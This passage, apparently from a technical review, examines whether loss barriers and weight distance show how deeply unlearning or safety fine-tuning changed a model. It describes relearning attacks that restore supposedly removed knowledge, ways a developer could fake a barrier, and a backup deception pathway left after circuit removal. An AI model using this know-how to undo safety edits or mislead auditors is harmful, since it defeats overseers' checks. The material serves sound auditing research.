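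*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that text models fine-tuned from one parent can fall into a small set of basins with barriers between them. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore produce a barrier without removing anything. A useful control is to fine-tune the original model several times on harmless data and check whether the edit's barrier is higher than the barriers between those runs.

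### The same network with its units swapped

Independently trained networks can also appear to be in different basins because they store the same units in a different order. Take a network with one input x and two hidden units, whose output is

a₁ReLU(w₁x) + a₂ReLU(w₂x),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and both output weights equal to 1, the network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is |x|. Swapping the two units gives w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1, and the output is still |x|. But halfway between the two networks, both input weights are zero, and the output is zero for every x.

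At point t on the line, the output is |1−2t|·|x|. If the task is to compute |x| for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the mean squared error is 0 at both ends, 1/12 at t = 1/4 and 1/3 at the midpoint. The two networks are √8, or about 2.8, apart in weight space, although they compute the same function.

A curved path does not help in this small network. Any path has to take w₁ from 1 to −1, and when w₁ is zero the one remaining unit cannot produce |x|. Adding a third unit solves the problem. The third unit gets an input weight of 1, and the first unit's output weight is gradually shifted onto it. The first unit now contributes nothing, so its input weight can change sign without affecting the output. It can then take over from the second unit in the same way, which frees the second unit to change sign and take over from the third, completing the swap. Draxler and colleagues make this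 argument for a small network that computes XOR, and suggest that such spare capacity helps to explain the flat paths between large networks.

A hidden layer with n units has n! equivalent orderings, and there is no reason to expect two independent training runs to settle on the same one. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that these differences in ordering explain most of the barriers between independently trained networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) restates the conjecture as applying to sufficiently wide networks and to most, but not all, of the solutions that training finds. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, for a simple class of networks without nonlinearities, reordering units can connect perfect solutions that no path would otherwise join.

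### Aligning models before interpolating

To remove this kind of barrier, researchers reorder one network's units to match the other's before they interpolate. If P is the matrix that reorders a hidden layer, they replace the weights into the layer, W₁, with PW₁, the layer's biases, b, with Pb, and the weights out of the layer, W₂, with W₂Pᵀ. The reordered network computes the same function.

Three methods for choosing P are common. Activation matching pairs units that respond similarly to the same inputs. Weight matching pairs units whose incoming and outgoing weights are similar. Learned matching searches for the ordering that gives the interpolated model the lowest loss. *Git Re-Basin* (2022), by Ainsworth and colleagues, presented an algorithm of each kind and connected large ResNets without a barrier. It failed to do so with thin networks, and concluded that reordering is only part of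 the explanation.

Alignment matters most for comparisons with a reference model trained from scratch. Without it, a barrier between that model and the original may only reflect a difference in the order of their units. An edited model inherits the original's order and normally needs no alignment. In the study of text models above, the best alignment found between models fine-tuned from one parent left every unit in place, so reordering did not explain the barriers between them. A reference model for TOFU can also start from the same pretrained weights as the original, since the facts to be forgotten are introduced only in fine-tuning.

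Many image classifiers need a further correction because they use batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs by their mean and standard deviation. The network stores both values during training for later use. An interpolated network was never trained, so it has no valid stored values. Garipov and colleagues recompute them at each point on the path with one extra pass over the data. Without this step, incorrect statistics could produce a barrier even when the two models share a basin.

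Interpolation also weakens the signals inside the network. Suppose two matched units have inputs with variance 1 and correlation ρ. The average of their inputs has variance (1+ρ)/2, which is less than 1 unless ρ = 1, and the shrinkage can compound over many layers. *REPAIR* (2022) corrects this by rescaling. According to *PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA)* (2023), REPAIR sets the mean and variance of each feature to values interpolated between those of the two original networks.

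This correction cut the barrier between aligned ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 from 16% to 1.5%. The rescaled models no longer lie exactly on the line between the two sets of weights, so the result is weaker evidence of a shared basin than constant loss along that line would be. Language models generally use normalisation that computes its statistics afresh for every input, so they have no stored values to correct.

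### Transformers

Reordering units is not enough for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, because they have other symmetries. The attention heads in a layer, which move information between tokens, can swap places. The whole internal representation that passes from layer to layer can also be rotated if the surrounding weights are rotated to compensate.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) accounts for these symmetries when aligning small transformers trained from different random weights. The table shows the barriers above the chord for the image model on CIFAR-10 and the language model on a collection of books.

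| Alignment | Image transformer | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering only | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, with rotations | 0.00 | 0.41 |

If the losses use natural logarithms, a barrier of 0.41 means that the worst model on the line typically gives the correct token about 66% of the probability expected from the endpoints. Without alignment, that share is about 1%.

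Learned matching chooses the alignment that minimises the loss of models near the middle of the line between the two models, so it directly optimises what the test measures. But it has much less freedom than a search for a curved path, because every alignment it can choose leaves the model's function unchanged. If a barrier remains, the search may just have missed a better alignment.

These models had six layers each, far fewer than the language models in most unlearning experiments. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) similarly summarises the wider evidence as showing that straight-line connectivity typically fails on the raw weights and often appears once researchers account for symmetries. According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), vision transformers seem easier to align than language transformers.

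*Beyond Structural Symmetries* also describes a result that could weaken the path test. As models get wider, independently trained ones tend to become linearly connected even without alignment. A proposed explanation is that each model's layers respond little to the directions that the other's layers use, so the averaged model behaves like an ensemble of the two. If this holds for large language models, there may be no barrier even between an original model and a reference model trained from scratch. The absence of a barrier between the original and an edited model would then be almost no evidence of how deep the edit was.

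## Whether a shared basin means a shared mechanism

A barrier between an original and an edited model is useful to a safety auditor only if it reveals something about how the two models work. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if the straight line between two trained networks crosses a barrier, even after researchers match up their units, the networks rely on different features of the input. The basin hypothesis also needs the reverse claim to hold, that networks with no barrier between them rely on the same features, but there is much less support for it.

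### Mechanisms as invariances

An image classifier might recognise a plane by its shape or by the sky behind it, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures would not show which. Lubana and colleagues tell the two apart by changing one feature at a time. They treat each picture as the product of independent features, such as shape and background. An intervention sets one feature to a random value and leaves the others alone. A model is invariant to the intervention on feature i if its loss stays the same on average:

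L(D) = E_α [ L(D with feature i set to α) ].

Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions. A model that classifies images by shape is therefore dissimilar to one that classifies them by background, even if they agree on every ordinary image.

This definition concerns behaviour, so two models could use different internal steps and still count as similar. It covers whether a model depends on a feature, but not how strongly or in which direction. It also requires a list of features that researchers can vary independently, which nobody has for the text that language models process.

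To keep the testing manageable, Lubana and colleagues prove that a model invariant to each of two interventions is also invariant to both together. The proof assumes that the invariance also holds on already altered inputs, but the definition checks it only on the original data. Suppose three cues always agree with the correct label, and a model goes with the majority. Randomising any one cue leaves its loss unchanged, but randomising two raises it. Similar redundancy could mislead a safety audit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal mechanisms, gives the example of a backup pathway that emerges after developers remove a circuit for deception.

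### Fine-tuning away a planted cue

Lubana and colleagues tested the conjecture by adding a 3×3-pixel box to CIFAR-10 pictures, in a position that depended on the class. Networks tend to learn the easiest feature, so a model trained on these pictures learns to use the box. They then compared accuracy on pictures with the usual box, with no box, with the box in a random position, and with the box kept but the picture behind it replaced. On the last set, a model that uses only the box still scores highly, while one that uses only the picture scores about 10%, which is chance.

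VGG-13 and ResNet-18 classifiers were trained on pictures with a box, then fine-tuned for 100 epochs on pictures without it. With a small or medium initial learning rate, the straight line from the original model to the fine-tuned one had no loss barrier on pictures with the box, and the fine-tuned model still used the box. With a large initial learning rate, a barrier appeared and the fine-tuned model ignored the box.

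When the box perfectly predicted the label in the original training, fine-tuning produced a barrier even with a small learning rate. The original model had learned nothing useful about the pictures themselves, so it had to learn a new way to classify them during fine-tuning.

The cue persists at lower learning rates because the clean pictures contain no boxes, so the loss on them does not directly penalise the model for using boxes. Fine-tuning on harmless text may leave an unwanted behaviour in place for the same reason.

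These results fit the conjecture, but they do not separate the barrier from the size of the weight change. Lubana and colleagues themselves compare fine-tuning at a large learning rate to training from scratch. A better test would compare fine-tuned models that are equally far from the original in weight space, some with a barrier and some without.

### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

If barriers accompany changes of mechanism, creating a barrier might force such a change. Connectivity-based fine-tuning tries to do this. It starts from the original weights θ_C and uses two labelled datasets, D_C with the cue and a much smaller D_NC without it. With K classes, it minimises

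L_task + L_barrier + L_inv / K.

The task loss, L_task, is the ordinary classification loss on D_NC. It keeps the model accurate when no cue is present.

The barrier loss raises the loss on D_C along the line back to the original model:

L_barrier = E_t | 1 − L(D_C; (1−t)θ + tθ_C) |.

At each step, the method picks a random t between 0 and 1 and pushes the loss at that point towards 1, where the model typically gives the correct class a probability of about 37%. Without this target, the method could raise the loss without limit.

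The invariance loss compares the model's internal representations just before its final layer:

L_inv = Σ_k ‖ mean representation of class k in D_C − mean representation of class k in D_NC ‖².

The barrier loss pushes the model away from its old mechanism. The invariance loss encourages the model to represent planes with and without a box in the same way, which steers it towards a mechanism that ignores the box.

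In the main experiment, 60% of the original training pictures had a box, and fine-tuning used 2,500 clean pictures. The table gives ResNet-18's percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training | No box | Usual box | Random box | Box kept, picture replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |
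| The same without the barrier loss | 75.8 | 93 | 69.3 | 24.4 |
| Training from scratch on the clean pictures | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 9.69 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model usually predicted the class the box indicated, even when that class was wrong. After connectivity-based fine-tuning, the box had almost no effect on accuracy. The last row shows a reference model trained without boxes. The box has just as little effect on this model, but its overall accuracy is much lower, so connectivity-based fine-tuning evidently kept much of what the original model had learned about the pictures.

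Either the barrier loss or the invariance loss alone achieved most of the improvement in accuracy with a random box, which was still 69.3% without the barrier loss and 68.8% without the invariance loss. The barrier loss mattered much more on CIFAR-100, where the box's colour and position together identified one of 100 classes. Removing it there cut accuracy with a random box from 36.4% to 17.5%.

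Even the full method only partly succeeded on CIFAR-100. The model scored 65.0% with the usual box and 42.7% without one, so it was still using the cue.

The method is also an imperfect test of the conjecture, which concerns two models that both have low loss on the same data. Values of the random t near 0 are about 60% as likely as values near ½, so the barrier loss also raises the edited model's own loss on pictures with the box. This resembles unlearning by gradient ascent with a limit, and it could change the mechanism even if no ridge forms between the two models. Siddiqui and colleagues later adapted connectivity-based fine-tuning for unlearning.

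### What the proof establishes

The conjecture says that a barrier between two models implies that they have different invariances. Lubana and colleagues offer a proof for a simplified case. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and outputs their average. Several input features each determine a yes-or-no label perfectly, but some are more complex, meaning that they need more cut-off points to separate the two answers.

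The proof first shows that if the loss is zero all along the line between two solutions, each hidden unit must be active on the same inputs in both networks. The next step uses an earlier result that gradient descent uses only the simplest predictive feature. The last step is an argument that features of different complexity activate the units at different rates, so no reordering of the units can make the two networks match. Networks that rely on features of different complexity therefore have a barrier between them.

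This theorem shows that different mechanisms imply a barrier, while the conjecture is the reverse, that a barrier implies different mechanisms. To prove the conjecture, Lubana and colleagues would have to show that networks with the same invariances also have matching patterns of active units, up to reordering. If the patterns match, the loss stays at zero along the line between the networks because no unit switches on or off. But only experiments support the step from the same invariances to matching patterns. In those experiments, networks with 512 hidden units that relied on the same feature could be joined without a barrier, in one case only after reordering the units.

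That step can fail in a small network. Take a network with three hidden units and all output weights fixed at 1, so that its output is

ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x) + ReLU(w₃x).

The input weights (1, −½, −½) and (½, ½, −1) both give exactly |x|, so the two networks share every invariance. Halfway between them, the weights are (¾, 0, −¾), and the output is only ¾|x|. Reordering the units doesn't remove this error, because one network has a single unit for positive inputs and the other has two. Gradient descent can reach either solution, depending on the signs of the starting weights.

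The conjecture therefore cannot hold for every network if reordering is the only symmetry allowed. It may still hold approximately for wide networks, where random starting weights would divide the units almost evenly between positive and negative inputs. Later work has sometimes treated the conjecture as settled. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, for example, cites Lubana and colleagues as showing that a missing linear connection indicates reliance on different attributes.

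### No barrier does not mean the same mechanism

Even if the conjecture is true, its converse does not follow. Lubana and colleagues point to a counterexample in linear regression, where the loss is zero everywhere on the straight line between any two exact solutions.

Suppose a model predicts y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ describes an object's shape and x₂ its background, and in the training data both always equal y. A model with weights (1, 0) uses only shape, and one with weights (0, 1) uses only background. Every point on the line between them has weights that add up to 1, so every point predicts y perfectly on the training data and there is no loss barrier between the two models. But they use different mechanisms, so if someone randomises the background, the first model stays accurate and the second fails.

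The paper's theorem does not rule this out, because the two features are equally complex. Lubana and colleagues argue that such cases are unlikely in practice because gradient descent would learn all equally simple features at once. That argument is weak for safety edits, because their training objective may be chosen to suppress one feature and keep another.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues state the converse differently in two versions of their work. *A Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity*, the workshop version, says that linearly connected solutions are mechanistically similar. The full paper says that its claims do not exclude connections between dissimilar models, though its summary table describes these as mainly theoretical exceptions.

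Other experiments show that a model's behaviour can change with little change in its loss. *Flat oceans* (2026) reports that loss and classification error usually stayed low along straight lines between the weights of closely related digit classifiers, while the outputs varied appreciably. *Deep Model Merging* (2024), a survey, similarly concludes that any given solution has models close to it with about the same loss but meaningfully different predictions. These differences in output do not prove that the models have different invariances.

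### Text classifiers with different strategies

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* gives the best evidence that barriers can track differences researchers didn't deliberately create. Juneja and colleagues studied 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training data and the random starting weights of the final layer.

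Some models took a shortcut and answered yes whenever the two sentences shared the same words. They accepted that "The dog scared the cat" implies "The dog was scared by the cat". A diagnostic test called HANS contains pairs like this, where the right answer is no.

The researchers grouped the models by their convexity gap, which is the most that the loss rises above the chord between any two points on the line joining a pair of models. Because the gap is calculated over every segment of that line, it can reveal a ridge near a good model even when the other endpoint has a very high loss. They measured it on ordinary test sentences, without using HANS.

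Twelve models formed a separate group. They averaged 83.9% accuracy on ordinary sentences, against 84.4% for the others, but 9.6% on the word-overlap part of HANS, against 30.1%. They tended to do better than the others on a part of HANS that penalises a shortcut based on phrase structure. This suggests that they treated sentences as unordered collections of words, and were not just worse overall.

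The groups differ partly in how much they relied on the word-overlap shortcut. Guessing would score 50% on these pairs, so even the larger group usually followed the shortcut. A definition based only on whether a model depends on a feature could miss this difference, although the barriers reflected it.

Several other results weaken the link between barriers and strategies:

- On a paraphrase task, the two groups' average scores on the diagnostic test were close, at 0.436 and 0.424 on a scale from 0 to 1.
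- On a grammar task, a single model out of 48 accounted for all the substantial barriers.
- RoBERTa, a similar model with longer pretraining, had barriers of about the same size but no clear groups.
- Weight distance also predicted the models' strategies well, so the barriers may add little to a simpler measurement.

The experiment also provides evidence against the converse. On lines between two models that relied on word overlap, the loss on HANS was markedly lower between the endpoints than at them. Models in the same basin therefore behaved differently on this diagnostic test, though accuracy did not consistently improve between the endpoints.

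Testing the conjecture on a modern language model would require both measuring a path between two models and comparing their invariances, by finding which features of a request each model responds to. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) supplies paths, including the straight line from the pretrained Llama-2 7B to its chat version.

### What an auditor can infer

A loss barrier on ordinary tasks between an original model and an edited one is some evidence that the edit changed how the model works, provided that both models do well on those tasks and that fine-tuning on harmless data does not produce barriers of the same size. The barrier does not show that the targeted capability is gone, because the change might concern an unrelated skill, or the edit might have added a new mechanism and left the old one in the weights.

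A barrier also does not show where in the network the change lies. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) compared the internal features of BERT models with the two strategies and found the differences concentrated in the later layers.

A developer can also create a barrier without changing the model's behaviour. An attention head's value matrix and output matrix act one after the other, so multiplying the first by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves the head's output unchanged. Halfway between the original and rescaled weights, the factors are 5.5 and 0.55, and the head's output is about three times its original size. The conjecture excludes barriers that come from such symmetries, so an auditor has to undo these transformations before measuring the barrier.

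Lubana and colleagues corrected only for reordering and argued that other symmetries were unlikely to matter for networks found by ordinary training. Theus and colleagues later showed that rotations matter for independently trained transformers. A barrier is also weaker evidence if the developer trained the model to have one, as in connectivity-based fine-tuning.

If the auditor finds no barrier, the auditor can't conclude anything from the conjecture, although some work on unlearned language models treats a low-loss path as a sign of a shared mechanism. The experiments with planted cues give some reason to suspect that light fine-tuning left the old mechanism in place. The auditor can check this directly by changing the inputs.

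For refusal training, that could mean rewording a harmful request to remove its alarming words, and putting those words into a harmless request. If refusals follow the words and not the harm, the edit taught the model to recognise vocabulary. This test shows what triggers a refusal, but the auditor needs a relearning test to find out whether the model still has the knowledge to answer.

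## Image classifiers, where true removal can be checked

The most direct test of the basin hypothesis uses small image classifiers, because researchers can retrain them without the forget set and see what true removal looks like. Siddiqui and colleagues ran twelve unlearning methods alongside a reference model retrained this way and attacked every model the same way. They then checked whether weight distance or a barrier could have predicted which edits would survive.

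### Why the forgotten pictures had to be unusual

The original model was a ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs (passes over the data). In the main experiment, the forget set was 500 of the 5,000 aeroplane pictures. A second version drew the 500 from all ten classes. Each unlearning method was allowed 100 epochs. The reference model started from the same random weights as the original and trained only on the other 49,500 pictures.

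To attack each model, the researchers fine-tuned it for 10 epochs on the retain set plus 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten pictures. They then measured its accuracy on forgotten pictures not used in the attack. An edit met their standard if the edited model scored no higher than the reference model.

This comparison works only for some pictures. A classifier can recognise a typical aeroplane it has never seen, because the picture resembles other aeroplanes. Even before the attack, the reference model was almost always right about typical pictures and randomly chosen ones, since most pictures in a class are typical. A high score on such pictures could therefore reflect ordinary generalisation.

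Siddiqui and colleagues instead chose atypical pictures, using published scores of how consistently networks classify each picture correctly. The reference model got fewer than half of these right. If an edited model scores far higher on them after the same fine-tuning, it must have kept something from its earlier training on those pictures.

### Recovery from retained pictures alone

Several of the methods train directly on the forget set. SCRUB pushes the model's outputs away from the original model's on forgotten pictures and keeps them close to the original's on retained pictures. Random relabelling gives each forgotten picture a new random label at every step. Circuit breaking acts on internal activations, as it does in language models.

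All three lowered accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes to around 50%, near the reference model's level. Fine-tuning on retained pictures alone then raised it to nearly 100%, but barely changed the reference model's accuracy. The attack used no forgotten pictures, so the difference must come from information that unlearning had left in the weights.

Adding forgotten aeroplanes to the attack raised the reference model's score slightly. When the forgotten pictures came from all ten classes, its score did not rise, presumably because one odd picture gives little information about another. The edited models again recovered to nearly 100%, and the methods ranked in the same order.

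A common privacy check, which uses a model's loss on a picture to guess whether the picture was in the training data, would have missed the problem. It was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the reference model, and random guessing would be right half the time. Siddiqui and colleagues used a simple version, and a stronger one might do better. TAR, the method that kept hazardous biology scores lowest in Che and colleagues' comparison of language models, added no resistance here when applied after another unlearning method.

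The attack also brought back less when it fine-tuned the SCRUB model on test pictures, which the model had never seen, than when it used the retain set. This fits the basin hypothesis. The original weights have low loss on the retain set, so training on it could pull a nearby edited model back towards those weights. Measuring the distance to the original weights during the attack would test this explanation, but the paper does not report that distance.

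### Barriers on the way to the original model

On the straight line from the original model to the reference model, accuracy dropped sharply and then recovered. Siddiqui and colleagues report similar barriers for two methods with some resistance to relearning, catastrophic forgetting and L1-sparse. Catastrophic forgetting fine-tunes on the retain set with weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step. L1-sparse uses a penalty that drives many weights to zero. The line to the SCRUB model showed no barrier, so the results together fit the pattern the hypothesis predicts.

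The reference model's barrier is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model might have had one even if nobody had removed any pictures. Frankle and colleagues found barriers between copies trained on the same data. Training a second network from the same starting weights on all 50,000 pictures would show how much of the barrier came from the missing 500.

The measurement method may also have raised some barriers. ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation, and the researchers interpolated its stored means and variances along with the weights instead of recomputing them at each point. Accuracy could therefore fall even between two models in the same basin. SCRUB's flat line shows that this interpolation does not always create a barrier, but the error is likely to grow with the distance between the two models' weights, so the measured barrier may partly reflect that distance.

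### Distance and the kind of edit

Methods that moved the weights further were generally harder to reverse. Random relabelling, circuit breaking and SCRUB moved the weights only a little and were easy to reverse, while catastrophic forgetting and L1-sparse moved them further and were harder to reverse. Fine-tuning on the retain set without a penalty on the weights did not make the model forget.

The researchers support this relationship by comparing bar heights with attack results, but they report no correlation coefficient. Each result comes from a single run, which they justify by the size of the differences.

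Distance is also confounded with what the methods train on. The easily reversed methods trained directly on the forget set to change the model's response to it. Catastrophic forgetting and L1-sparse weaken the weights in general and train only on retained pictures, which repairs only what those pictures need. These edits might resist relearning because they destroyed the old information, with the large distance as a by-product.

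### Three interventions

To find out whether separating the models causes resistance, Siddiqui and colleagues built three methods that do it deliberately.

- Weight distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set. In a network with 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the model a distance of about 0.02 × √11,000,000, or 66.
- Distance regularisation minimises R(θ) − μ‖θ − θ₀‖, where R is the retain loss, θ₀ the original weights and μ the strength of the push away from them.
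- Connectivity-based fine-tuning, adapted from Lubana and colleagues, raises the loss at the midpoint between the original and edited models while keeping the edited model's retain loss low.

The noise and distance methods resisted relearning much better than the existing methods. Connectivity-based fine-tuning produced a larger barrier than the other unlearning methods but moved the weights relatively little, and it resisted relearning less well than either the noise or the distance methods. The researchers conclude that distance predicts resistance more reliably than a barrier does.

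That conclusion is reasonable for these experiments, but it does not make barriers irrelevant. Connectivity-based fine-tuning substantially improved resistance when applied after SCRUB or circuit breaking, and so did distance regularisation. Connectivity-based fine-tuning also trains the barrier directly, and a barrier made this way may be weaker evidence of forgetting than one that arises as a side effect of it.

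The next table shows how resistance depended on the length of unlearning. The figures are percentages, and the attack used retained pictures only.

| Method | Unlearning epochs | Forget accuracy before attack | Forget accuracy after attack | Test accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic forgetting | 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 |
| Catastrophic forgetting | 30 | 77.8 | 93.6 | 93.2 |
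| Catastrophic forgetting | 100 | 41.8 | 66.1 | 92.8 |
| Weight distortion | 1 | 43.5 | 61.1 | 90.1 |
| Weight distortion | 100 | 45.8 | 58.6 | 89.6 |

Catastrophic forgetting needed nearly the whole budget, by which point it had taken almost as long as training a new model. Weight distortion worked after one epoch, but not completely, because accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose by 13 points during an attack that barely changed the reference model. General repair of the model may explain part of that rise, since test accuracy also increased by almost 4 points.

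### Did distance cause the resistance?

The interventions changed more than the distance from the original weights. Adding noise to every weight also damages what the network had stored, and the retained pictures contain nothing that would restore its memory of the forgotten ones. The noise experiment therefore can't separate the effect of moving the weights from the effect of destroying information. Distance regularisation has the same problem if pushing the weights away disrupts the network.

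Moving the weights a long way without changing what the network computes would separate the effect of distance from the effect of removal. *WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) uses a network's symmetries to displace its weights while preserving its predictions. If such a move slowed relearning, distance itself would matter. But the move could not have removed anything, so the edit would be no deeper in terms of what the weights still contain.

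Distance could also protect a model only because the attack used a low learning rate, 0.00001. If the attack used the Adam optimiser, as the original training did, each step would change a weight by at most roughly 0.00001. Ten epochs are about 3,900 steps, so a weight could move about 0.04 in total, and only if nearly every step moved it in the same direction. Typical noise of 0.02 would be hard to reverse within that limit.

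The resistant models' scores had levelled off during the attack, which suggests that a few more epochs would not have changed them much. A higher learning rate might have. The image experiments used only one such setting, and Deeb and Roger broke a language-model defence by searching more widely.

### The cost in accuracy, and other datasets

The methods that best resisted relearning had the lowest test accuracy. After 100 epochs of weight distortion, the network classified 86.0% of test pictures correctly, compared with 93.8% after one epoch of catastrophic forgetting, which had hardly changed the model.

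Despite this loss, the network could still learn from the retained pictures. During the attack, its test accuracy climbed back to 89.6%, while its accuracy on the forgotten pictures stayed below 60%. General damage is therefore a less likely explanation for its resistance to relearning, which makes that resistance easier to interpret than that of the damaged TAR model in Che and colleagues' experiment.

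Siddiqui and colleagues describe their findings as consistent across datasets and architectures. The broad contrast between the reference model and easily reversed edits holds, but the details vary. The next table gives percentages for Imagenette, a small set of higher-resolution photographs.

| Model | Forget accuracy before attack | Forget accuracy after retain-only attack | Test accuracy after attack |
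|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 67.5 | 63.5 | 86.4 |
| SCRUB | 85.7 | 93.4 | 86.5 |
| Weight distortion | 74.0 | 78.9 | 84.7 |
| Distance regularisation | 84.4 | 73.9 | 84.3 |

Models edited with SCRUB and distance regularisation were both still far more accurate on the forgotten photographs than the reference model, so neither had fully unlearned them before the attack. Fine-tuning then moved their accuracies in opposite directions. Distance regularisation ended closest to the reference model but still 10 points above it, so none of the three edits met the researchers' standard.

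On CIFAR-100, where the forget set consisted of atypical apple images, connectivity-based fine-tuning resisted relearning well. The evidence for preferring distance over barriers therefore comes mainly from CIFAR-10.

Distance regularisation became easy to reverse on ResNet-34, which has almost twice as many weights as ResNet-18. The researchers suspect the cause is that they reused the ResNet-18 settings without adjusting them. They published weight distances only for ResNet-18, so it is unclear whether ResNet-34's weights stayed close to their starting values or moved far and the network relearned anyway. The second outcome would be a counterexample to the distance rule.

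### From single pictures to whole capabilities

A forget set of unusual pictures tests whether a network has memorized particular examples. Removing a whole class is closer to removing a capability, and even a reference model can then appear to relearn the class. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) attacked models missing a class without using any pictures. They fed random vectors into the network's last layer, labelled those with the least certain predictions as the missing class, and retrained only that layer.

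Under this attack, reference models on CIFAR-10 averaged 33% accuracy on a class they had never seen. The features they had learned from other classes were evidently good enough to identify some images of the missing class. SCRUB models also averaged 33%, so the attack gave no evidence that SCRUB had left more behind than retraining does. On CIFAR-100, the reference models averaged 47% and the SCRUB models 75%. A method's apparent depth can therefore depend on what it is used to remove and how researchers attack it.

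The closest parallel in language models supports the idea that a model's weights matter beyond its visible behaviour. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference model's outputs in both languages. It matched them almost perfectly, but it relearned Korean much faster than the reference model learned it. A model trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model.

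Lee and colleagues also tried starting points between these two. They suppressed the unwanted ability, shrank the weights and mixed in noise, then trained the damaged model to imitate the suppressed one. More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but took more computation to repair. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. Shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work. These results extend the noise experiment from remembered pictures to a language and arithmetic skills, but they too combine the effect of moving the weights far with the effect of damaging them.

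Adding noise to a model's weights during unlearning does not always slow relearning. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, repeatedly mixed in random noise and scored relearning by adding up the remaining error at each step, so a higher score means slower recovery. The noise slowed relearning in image classifiers. In Stable Diffusion, an image generator, adding noise to one unlearning method suppressed more of the unwanted content, cutting the nudity score from 0.413 to 0.224, but made the edit slightly easier to reverse, lowering the relearning score from 538 to 524.

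In language models, what an edit changes may matter more than how far it moves the weights. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak relationship between distance and resistance across methods for unlearning facts. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) trained models until the internal representations of toxic and harmless continuations were hard to tell apart. The edited models resisted relearning attacks that defeated earlier methods, and the edits were localised in neurons that encode toxicity.

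Refusal training differs from all these cases because it adds a behaviour and usually leaves the underlying knowledge intact. Damaging the weights and repairing them on ordinary text could erase the refusals along with everything else the repair data does not teach. A developer could include refusals in the repair data, but would have no reference model for how a deeply edited version should respond to fine-tuning. Without one, the developer has no natural threshold for judging a weight distance such as 66.

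## Unlearned language models: paths, distance and which weights moved

In small image classifiers, weight distance predicted resistance to relearning better than barriers did. Unlearned language models differ because the original model, the edited model and sometimes the reference model all come from the same pretrained model. Barriers between them are therefore rare and of little use for judging how deep an edit goes. Distance is also a poor indicator of depth, and researchers have begun to look at which weights an edit changed.

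### Paths between unlearned models

Cheng and Amiri looked for paths between pairs of models unlearned from the same original, using TOFU, MUSE and the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They count two models θ₁ and θ₂ as connected if some path φ(t) between them meets two conditions at every t:

L_r(φ(t)) ≤ (1−t)L_r(θ₁) + tL_r(θ₂)

L_f(φ(t)) ≥ (1−t)L_f(θ₁) + tL_f(θ₂)

L_r is the loss on the retain set, and L_f is the loss on the forget set. The experiments mostly measured benchmark scores instead of losses, so the barriers are in points on those scores.

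When two models were unlearned with the same method but different random seeds, NPO and SimNPO gave smooth curves between them on MUSE, and forgetting and retention both stayed good along those curves. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU sometimes gave smooth curves too, but the models they connected had unlearned poorly. The table shows the largest barrier on the forget-set scores for models of three sizes.

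| Share of data to forget | 1 billion weights | 3 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.1 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 8.2 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

Barriers shrank as the model or the forget set grew, but the unlearning also became less effective. If neither endpoint lost much of the targeted knowledge, models partway along the path have little of it to regain, so the flat paths in the bottom right corner may only reflect failed unlearning.

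Cheng and Amiri also propose smoothness as a sign that a forget set is easy to unlearn, because the largest barrier was 18.5 for a hard forget set and 10.3 for an easy one. But in the table, the paths were smoothest for large forget sets and large models, which they describe as the harder cases.

The training procedure also affected barriers. The largest barrier averaged 3.0 between models that differed only in random seed. This average rose to 8.8 when one of the two models was trained with curriculum learning, which controls the order of the training examples, and to 8.1 when one was trained with a second-order optimiser, which uses the curvature of the loss. The unlearning objective was the same in each pair, so a barrier between two edited models does not necessarily mean that one edit removed more than the other.

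### Different edits in one basin

Privacy leakage swung between −100 and +100 along a smooth path between two RMU models. The score starts from a test that uses the model's probabilities to tell forgotten news articles from articles that were not in its training data, and compares the result with a reference model's result on the same test. Near −100, the edited model gives almost every forgotten article a higher probability than the unseen ones. Near +100, it gives the forgotten articles lower probabilities, which also reveals which articles were in the training data.

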